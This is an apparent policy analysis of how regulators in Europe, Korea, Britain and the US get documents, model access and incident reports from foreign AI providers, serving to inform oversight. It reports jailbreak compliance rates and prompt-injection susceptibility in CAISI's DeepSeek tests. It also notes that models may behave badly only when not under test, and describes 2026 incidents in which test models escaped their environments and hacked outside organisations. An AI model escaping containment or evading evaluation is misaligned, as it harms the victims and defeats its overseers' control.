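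Other European authorities have fined Clearview much more. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, not counting further penalties the Dutch authority threatened for continued violations. Clearview appears to have paid none of them. No authority has announced a payment, and the company's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

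France's data protection authority sent Clearview a questionnaire, and the company answered only part of it and then ignored a formal notice. The authority counted this lack of cooperation as a separate breach when it set the fine, but the fine gave Clearview no practical reason to answer the remaining questions.

Regulators and campaigners have since sought to hold the people who run Clearview personally responsible. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Managers who face criminal charges may be unable to travel to Europe, even if the company keeps its money in America. Neither attempt appears to have produced documents or money yet.

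Clearview had also stopped offering its service to British organisations by the time the British regulator fined it, so the regulator could not threaten to shut it out of the market. The company wants images of European faces, which it can collect from the web without having customers in Europe.

### DeepSeek and the Italian order

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind it, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, and gave them 20 days to reply. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and whether they scraped personal data from the web. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026)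 gives the fullest account of the case.

The companies replied within two days. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app had been removed from the stores, but that people in Italy could still use the website and existing users still had access.

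On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. Its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) described their reply as "entirely unsatisfactory".

The order had limited practical effect. Christakis and Raj found it still in force a year later, but DeepSeek had not closed its website to Italians. The clearest evidence comes from Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which had its own case against DeepSeek about misleading consumers. In December 2025, more than ten months after the privacy order, AGCM officials opened the chatbot, asked it in Italian how it was, and put its answer on file. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, however, the service returned after DeepSeek made changes to its data protection. Christakis and Raj's account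 is more detailed and seems more reliable.

Italy's similar order against OpenAI in 2023 got better results. Before restoring ChatGPT in Italy, OpenAI added clearer privacy notices and a way to opt out of training. The two orders relied on much the same powers, but OpenAI was already a large business with paying customers in Europe, while DeepSeek offered a free product in Italy and did not advertise there.

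DeepSeek made some changes in Europe. Two weeks after the order, it published a privacy policy with a section for European users. In May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek named a Vienna firm a week later. But according to Christakis and Raj, its December 2025 policy still did not properly explain which online sources it collects personal data from or how, although the Garante had asked about this in its first letter. Ireland's authority also sent questions in January 2025 but has not published an outcome.

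### What South Korea did differently

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also wrote to DeepSeek at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek had no representative in Korea, so the regulator sent its questions by email. This time the company admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched its service worldwide. It appointed a local representative. On 15 February it withdrew its app from Korean app stores at the regulator's suggestion, though existing users kept access.

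The Korean regulator then got the kind of information the Italian one had asked for. It learned that DeepSeek had sent personal data, including the full text of users' prompts, to companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking for their consent. One recipient was Volcano Engine, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The regulator also learned that DeepSeek trained its models on users' prompts as well as public data. DeepSeek told investigators that it had never collected users' typing patterns, and that its privacy policy had said it would because the policy was written before the company decided what to collect.

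DeepSeek stopped transferring prompts in April and accepted the regulator's recommendations, which included deleting the prompts it had already sent. On 28 April it put the app back in the stores, about ten weeks after removing it. The recommendations then became binding. DeepSeek had to report on compliance within 60 days, and the regulator planned to inspect the company at least twice a year.

DeepSeek gave the Korean regulator answers but told another regulator that the law it enforces did not apply, so the company's Chinese nationality can't explain the difference. Christakis and Raj suggest that the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement made its threats more credible, and that DeepSeek had stronger reasons to want the Korean market. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced investigations or questions from authorities in more than a dozen European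 countries at once. A company in that position might well choose to cooperate where one regulator could settle the whole matter.

The regulators' timing may also have mattered. Italy's regulator, the Garante, issued its order two days after asking its questions, 18 days before its own deadline. It can reasonably reply that a company that denies being covered by the law does not need more time to answer, and that Italians' data were at risk in the meantime. But the order used up the Garante's main threat. DeepSeek had already pulled its app from Italian stores and had little more to lose by leaving the questions unanswered. The Korean regulator held back the app's return to stores as a reward until DeepSeek had answered.

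### Germany's attempt through the app stores

In May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending user data to China, or bring the transfers into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner turned to companies it could reach more easily, notifying Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

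Anyone can send such a notice. The platform has to consider it and make a decision, but it doesn't have to agree. Apple and Google did not remove the app, and Christakis and Raj found it still available in Germany in January 2026. They point out that the notice left private companies to settle a complicated privacy law dispute. If authorities in different countries sent conflicting notices, an app could be illegal content in one EU country and acceptable in another.

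The notices also had a legal weakness. Berlin argued that DeepSeek illegally transfers data to China, but under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a foreign company that collects data directly from European users is not making a "transfer". Christakis and Raj think that DeepSeek may well have broken other parts of the GDPR, but that Berlin relied on the wrong one. Apple and Google therefore had both a reasonable legal ground and a commercial reason not to act.

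To exclude a Chinese provider, the German regulator in Berlin had to rely on two American companies, Apple and Google. Its approach only had a chance because both do a lot of business in the EU and usually obey its laws. A binding order against the app stores would have been stronger than a notice, but it would probably have led to a court case about whether the app was illegal.

### Three companies before the same authority

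Italy's competition authority (AGCM) ran similar cases against companies from three countries at about the same time. It accused DeepSeek, Mistral and the Turkish company Scaleup, which sells a chatbot service called Nova AI, of not warning consumers clearly enough that AI models can make things up. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced the results together on 30 April 2026. All three companies had made binding commitments to add warnings in Italian, and the authority closed the cases without deciding whether any of them had broken the law.

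The same authority applied the same law to the same complaint in its cases on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one. It sent both a request for information when it opened the cases, and its decisions record how long each took to answer. This is probably about as close as regulators will come to a controlled comparison of nationalities.

AGCM sent DeepSeek its request on 2 April 2025, and the company answered on 22 September, nearly six months later (AGCM, 2025). The authority had asked for a full list of DeepSeek's services in Italy and the number of Italian users, according to ECC-Net Italia. AGCM sent Mistral its request on 3 June 2025 and received the answer eight weeks later, on 29 July (AGCM, 2026). DeepSeek, the Chinese company, took about three times as long as Mistral.

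Some of the delay may have come from trouble delivering the authority's letter in China. The authority published the opening of the DeepSeek case in its official bulletin in June, a step that the Mistral decision does not mention. Counted from that notice, DeepSeek took 14 weeks, which is still slower than Mistral but by a smaller margin.

DeepSeek told the authority that it had no offices or establishments outside China, but it still took part in the case like any European company. It hired the Milan office of an international law firm, asked to see the case file, attended a hearing and revised its proposals twice. It also agreed to translate its terms of use into Italian, which the authority described as the first national version of its site. Eight months earlier, DeepSeek had told Italy's privacy authority that it did not operate in the country, but it now acknowledged that Italians had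 been able to use its web chatbot since November 2023.

Mistral also argued that Italian law did not apply to it, at least until 29 May 2025, when it said it began actively offering its chatbot to Italians through a partnership with a phone company. It said that Italians being able to use the chatbot before then was not enough. DeepSeek made a similar argument to the privacy authority. Since Mistral is an EU company, lawyers probably deny jurisdiction whenever the facts allow it, wherever the provider is based.

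The comparison is limited evidence about whether companies would hand over documents. The authority wanted on-screen warnings, which are easy to add and which anyone can check by opening the chatbot. The companies gave up very little and avoided a finding against them. The authority did not ask for training records, internal safety tests or anything else the companies would badly want to keep private. A Chinese company that agrees to display a warning in Italian might still refuse to say which websites it scraped.

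In both decisions, the authority also relied on the company's own letter for most of the facts about it, from its offices to its advertising. The authority can reopen a case if that information proves incomplete, inaccurate or misleading, but it would first have to discover the problem. That is easier with a French company, because Italian authorities can ask French ones for help.

The commitments are binding, and breaking them can bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. After repeated breaches, the authority can also suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. Mistral's money is in the EU, so the authority would have some ability to enforce a fine. A fine on DeepSeek would face the same obstacle as Clearview's, and the authority's practical sanction would be to try again to block the service.

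None of the three providers was American. Judging by OpenAI's behaviour in 2023, a large American company would probably also have answered and offered commitments, but these cases can't confirm that.

### Exclusion from the market

If a regulator can't seize a provider's money, its strongest threat is to shut the provider out of the market. But the threat only works on a provider that wants to stay, and once the regulator has carried it out, the provider no longer has a reason to answer questions.

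DeepSeek could do without the European market. Its downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Christakis and Raj. They cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 11–18% in parts of Africa. European regulators helped keep its share low in the West but could not make it dependent on the West. Christakis and Raj also point out that restricting a Chinese provider in Europe mostly helps American ones, which is awkward for governments that want to depend less on the United States.

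A website is also hard to block, as the Italian case showed, and open weights are even harder. An order against DeepSeek's chatbot doesn't affect companies that run its model themselves. DeepSeek earns nothing from those companies, so it loses no revenue if a regulator prohibits that use.

The large American providers are more exposed because they have paying customers and staff in Europe. They have sometimes responded to a demand by holding back a product. In June 2023 Google was about to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU when the Irish data protection authority said it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks or any supporting documents. Google postponed the launch, gave the authority information and launched a month later. Meta paused its European plans for its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish authority objected to training on Facebook and Instagram posts, and launched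 the assistant there in March 2025.

Bard is probably the best example of a regulator getting documents from a foreign provider quickly. Google wanted to launch and the Irish authority's questions were delaying it, so the authority did not need to fine Google or block anything. Google's Irish headquarters also helped because it gave the company one main regulator to satisfy. A regulator has more leverage just before a launch than afterwards, when users would notice the loss of the product and some would blame the regulator.

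The best measure of how often providers delay or withhold models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation was the likely main cause of 56 of these 68 cases, and most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models.

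Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in both markets, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and were slower to explain how the rules apply to language models. This probably accounts for much of the gap between the two markets, and it suggests that a provider's decision to stay out of a market depends on how the regulator behaves as well as on the text of the law.

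The study bases its attributions of cause on public sources and labels them tentative. A company that isn't ready to launch may also prefer to blame a regulator. All four providers are American, so the study can't show whether a Chinese or European provider would have been more or less willing to stay away. It also measures launches, so it can't show how many companies refused to hand over documents and launched anyway.

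Even with those caveats, the four providers' threat to stay away looks fairly weak. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four delayed or withheld a public release in either market, though they limited some specialised models to selected organisations. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could build on that model from the first day. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but during the period it covered, the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers may become more reluctant to launch in the EU now that refusing to hand over documents can cost them 3% of their worldwide turnover.

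## Which governments get to test a frontier model?

A regulator that has a provider's documents still depends on the provider's account of what its model can do. To check that account, the regulator has to test the model, and the strongest models run only on computers the provider controls. A government therefore needs evaluation access, meaning permission and the technical means to test the model, which it can get by agreement or by legal compulsion.

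In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking that Anthropic announced in April. The EU didn't get access to Mythos until September, although it got a new OpenAI model about a week after release. Both companies are American, and Britain and the EU are both foreign to them, so the providers' nationality can't fully explain these differences in access.

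### What testers need

With the simplest kind of access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as a paying customer would. This is enough to learn how the product behaves. But commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards needs a version with weaker safeguards or none. A tester who has the model's weights can do more, such as retraining the model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed.

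Testers also need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests the institute has been building since 2023. In the simpler ones, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview, the first version, succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

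The hardest tests are "cyber ranges", which simulate an attack on a whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish one 32-step range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not finish a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so ten attempts at one range could take a billion. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million limit. A tester with a much smaller token budget would probably have reported weaker performance. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

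Results also go out of date quickly. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. About a month separated the two versions. A government that tests a model once, or tests only the version the provider chooses, may learn little about the version customers use.

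### Testing by agreement

AISI has no power to demand access to a model. It relies on the companies' cooperation, which the British government has set out in memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). Neither is legally binding.

The American arrangement is similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that the May agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards.

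The official announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributes the renegotiation of these agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI plan. A future administration could therefore rewrite them again or lose interest in them.

President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes its approach as collaboration with the private sector. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), by the commentator Goryachev, reports that an August framework lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The American government therefore has a standing offer of early access to American models, which probably puts it ahead of most foreign governments. But no American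 statute gives CAISI a right to test a model if the developer refuses. The government can apply other kinds of pressure, but its testers formally need permission, as British testers do.

### Testing by compulsion

The EU is the exception, because Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to test general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for withholding documents.

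*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations. It can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks to the EU from the most capable models. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also start with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's own testing and safeguards. Because a compliance test comes only after a request for information, a provider can delay it by answering slowly.

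The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission can demand, including ordinary queries, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matters for tests that use a billion tokens, and can make the provider turn off logging so that it can't see what the testers are looking for.

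The AI Office can use outside experts to run the tests. The Commission can choose them through an open call, hire them under its purchasing rules, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel that advises it on AI. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could still be a problem because companies that know how to test frontier models usually learned by working for the developers. A provider can object to an expert but can't veto one.

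These rules restrict the nationality of testers, not providers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the scientific panel at 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

As with documents, the Commission can't seize the weights of a company outside Europe, and a fine works only if the company has European revenue. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the EU market. If the company's home government forbade it to share the model abroad, the company would have to break one government's rules or the other's.

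The AI Office may also be short of staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the team that began enforcement in August at 36 people. Those 36 are probably most of the safety unit, or the part of it that handles enforcement. The figure of 140 covers the whole office, which also does work unrelated to frontier models, so about 40 is the more useful figure for judging how much testing the EU could do.

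| Tester | Basis for access | What the tester can get | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Non-binding agreements | Whatever the company offers, often before release | No penalty |
| CAISI (United States) | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | No penalty under the agreements |
| AI Office (EU) | Article 92 of the AI Act | Anything the provider's employees can use, including weights | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible exclusion from the market |
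| ENISA (EU) | The company's invitation | Whatever the company offers | No penalty |

### How long the EU waited

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. It shared the model with selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. AISI also had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

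The Commission met Anthropic repeatedly without getting access to the model. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that the talks had not led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The company reportedly said it would have to consult Washington first.

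Around the start of June, Anthropic offered ENISA access. The US government then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access, and MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) linked the delay to the US restriction.

On 10 September a Commission spokesman said that ENISA had received Mythos 5, a later version, and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was five months after the first announcement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months, counting from when selected partners received Mythos 5. Both figures are fair, but they measure the wait for different versions.

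OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access in May to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The offer came in writing from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it within about a week.

How much the delay mattered depends on how quickly the models were improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Even at AISI's estimated rate, capabilities would more than double during a five-month wait. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer at the May hearing, pointing out that companies were already using less sophisticated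 models to find and patch their own weaknesses. That is a good argument about defence, but it doesn't help an agency find out what the new model can do.

It is also unclear how useful ENISA's access is. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency received, and different safeguards can produce different results. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch wire report, adds that the newer Mythos 5.1 remained closed for the time being. It also describes ENISA as using the model to look for vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities in European networks is a different job from measuring how dangerous the model is, and it may not require a version without safeguards.

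### Why Britain got Mythos before the EU

Foreign nationality did not decide access. Britain and the EU waited quite different lengths of time for Mythos, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not treat the EU equally well.

Company policy is the best explanation for the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had decided to keep Mythos to a small group, and OpenAI, according to LaCasse, moved to offer itself as an alternative while Anthropic was under pressure. The September comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because Astra was already released and Mythos was not, so OpenAI gave up less by giving ENISA access. The May offer, made before the Commission could fine anyone, is better evidence that OpenAI was more willing.

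Skill is one of several possible causes of Britain's advantage over the EU. AISI had run the same tests on earlier models since 2023, so it could tell Anthropic and everyone else how Mythos compared with them. That comparison is useful to a company, which can also trust the institute to handle a dangerous model competently. CEPS argues that the EU should build a similar ability inside the AI Office, so that it doesn't have to ask a private company for access.

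Security ties may be another reason. Britain and the United States share intelligence more closely than either does with the EU as a whole, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of a British intelligence agency. An American company, or a US official it consulted, might therefore be more willing to give Britain access. But AISI got access to Mythos before the American restrictions of June, and no public evidence shows that the US government chose Britain.

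The EU's legal powers may have worked against it at first. AISI can't fine Anthropic, so the company risks little by showing it a model with worrying abilities. ENISA can't fine Anthropic either, but it is an EU agency, and Anthropic could expect anything ENISA learned to reach the Commission.

The EU got access to Mythos in September, five weeks after its new powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. In May a Commission spokesman had said that the AI Office would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. The Next Web acknowledges the Commission's silence but still calls the handover one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create. This seems too generous, because the power to demand a model belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA, and the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive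 engagement" with Anthropic.

Article 92 might not have settled the matter even if the Commission could have enforced it in April. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that sharing a model with a few approved partners did not place it there. The Commission would have had a decent reply if any of those partners was using the model in Europe, but a legal dispute would have taken longer than the negotiations did.

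The Commission does not appear to have used the power since. In early December a spokesman said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission may want to read the replies before it asks for access to a model, since Article 92 allows a compliance test only if the information it has gathered is insufficient.

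Company policy probably explains most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Skill and security ties probably explain most of the gap between Britain and the EU, but Britain has both, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Canada and Australia would be a useful check, because they share intelligence with the United States but have smaller and newer AI institutes. If Anthropic said when it gave each country access, the answer would be clearer.

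Nationality had its clearest effect in June, when American government restrictions hindered the access that Anthropic had already agreed to give ENISA. A French company could not have faced those restrictions, although the French government might have imposed its own.

### Models that anyone can test

Any government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission or knowledge. It can download the weights, run them on its own machines, remove the safeguards and retrain the model.

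In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

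CAISI has an obvious interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, because it is an American agency and the Commerce Department, which runs it, is also responsible for promoting American industry. But anyone who doubts its findings can download the same weights and repeat the tests, while only a small group can repeat AISI's tests of Mythos.

For testing, whether a company publishes its model weights matters more than where the company is based. A European agency could have started testing a new DeepSeek model on the day it was published, without meeting the company, while it waited five months for a model from an American company. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the agency could test those on release too.

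The advantage has limits, because the strongest models are closed. CEPS cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a ranking based on users' preferences. That ranking probably understates the gap in specialised skills such as hacking. CEPS estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months. This gives governments a little time to prepare, but they can test a dangerous ability freely only once everyone else can have it too. If an agency finds that an open model helps people attack hospitals, it can warn the hospitals but can't recall the model.

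### What a test can't reveal

Testing shows how a model responds to the prompts testers think of, but not where its training data came from, whether the developer had a right to use it, or whether it included private messages. A tester may get a model to repeat a passage from its training data, which proves that the passage was there but reveals little about the rest. Answering those questions requires training records, which only the company has.

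Outside testers also can't see the company's internal findings. A developer may have found a problem months before release, weighed it against a deadline and gone ahead. It may also have a stronger model that it uses internally and has shown to nobody else. Testing the released model will reveal neither. Testers may even miss bad behaviour in the released model if it appears only rarely, or only when the model doesn't seem to be under test.

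Testing open weights also leaves a gap, because the weights are only part of the service that most people use. DeepSeek's chatbot could use a different version of the model from the published one, and the weights don't show where the company stores users' prompts. South Korea's regulator learned from DeepSeek's answers to its questions that the company had been sending users' prompts to another Chinese company. CAISI could not have discovered this by testing the downloaded model.

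A government that wants to oversee a Chinese provider can test the published models more freely than it can test Anthropic's, but it depends more on the company's goodwill for everything else. If an American provider has European revenue, the AI Office can in principle demand both the model and the records.

### Will foreign governments see the American audits?

American providers' internal findings may soon reach another group of outsiders. On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies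 to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

In December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce a plan for controls, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

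An auditor inside the company could see much of what government testers can't, including internal test results and decisions to release a model despite a known problem. Whether auditors will see this depends on contracts the companies haven't published. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish an audit report or send it to any government, including the American one.

The AI Office has the best chance of seeing the reports anyway, because the Commission could ask for them under its power to request documents. An audit report should also be easier to get than the model itself, since the company only has to send a file. A company might object that the audit is legally privileged because its lawyers commissioned it, or that the report contains security information the US government doesn't want sent abroad. The Commission could challenge either objection, but that would probably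 take months.

The accord could matter more for Meta than for the companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, because those companies have already committed to give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. An outside audit of Meta's models would give the Commission a new document to request.

Everyone else will have to rely on what the companies publish or choose to share. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. British or Indian officials can read these summaries as easily as Californian ones, but have no power to demand the full report.

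## Do incident reports reach regulators outside the provider's home country?

Incident reporting rules are meant to make AI providers tell regulators when something goes wrong, because a regulator that doesn't know about a problem can't ask for documents or a model. The best test of these rules so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the European Commission, the foreign authority with the clearest claim to a report, but lawyers still disagree about whether they had to.

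### What providers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers only models with systemic risk, sets no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident. For signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the code of practice adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have their own incident definitions and reporting deadlines.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
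|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
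| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
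| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |

Some American government contracts also set a 72-hour deadline, but for telling the customer.

The European definition of a reportable incident is much broader than the Californian one. If a model hacks a company and nobody gets hurt, the code of practice gives the provider five days to report it. In California the provider probably has no duty to report it unless the model deceived its developer or the damage was enormous.

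The deadlines start when the provider knows about the incident, which under the code of practice means knowing that its own model was involved. A provider that monitors its tests poorly finds out later and therefore gets more time to report.

California's law lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries without the companies' names.

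### Who heard about the summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it published a notice saying it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward publicly five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The police and the public therefore heard about the attack from the victim before they heard from the provider. Hugging Face has since made a claim against OpenAI.

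OpenAI also notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to the news site Euractiv. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the notification as a formal serious incident report that the Act may not have required. The date OpenAI realised its models were involved is apparently not public, so it's hard to say whether the company met the code's five-day deadline.

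An unsigned web article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, cites an official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before going public. An anonymous article is weak evidence, but this one fits Euractiv's account of OpenAI. It also gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's discovery, reporting that Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and found six problematic runs across three incidents, the earliest in April. If this is right, Anthropic went about three months without knowing that one of its models had entered someone else's systems, and no reporting rule could have led to a report before the company checked.

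By 31 July, Commission officials had said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Neither company is publicly known to have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are confidential, so they may have done so, but they probably didn't have to. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The closest fit in California's definition is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The companies could reply that breaking out of a test environment isn't deception, and that the law also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's act was not yet in force, and no general federal law required a report. So the EU, a foreign regulator, seems to have had a stronger claim to a report from these companies than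 their home state did.

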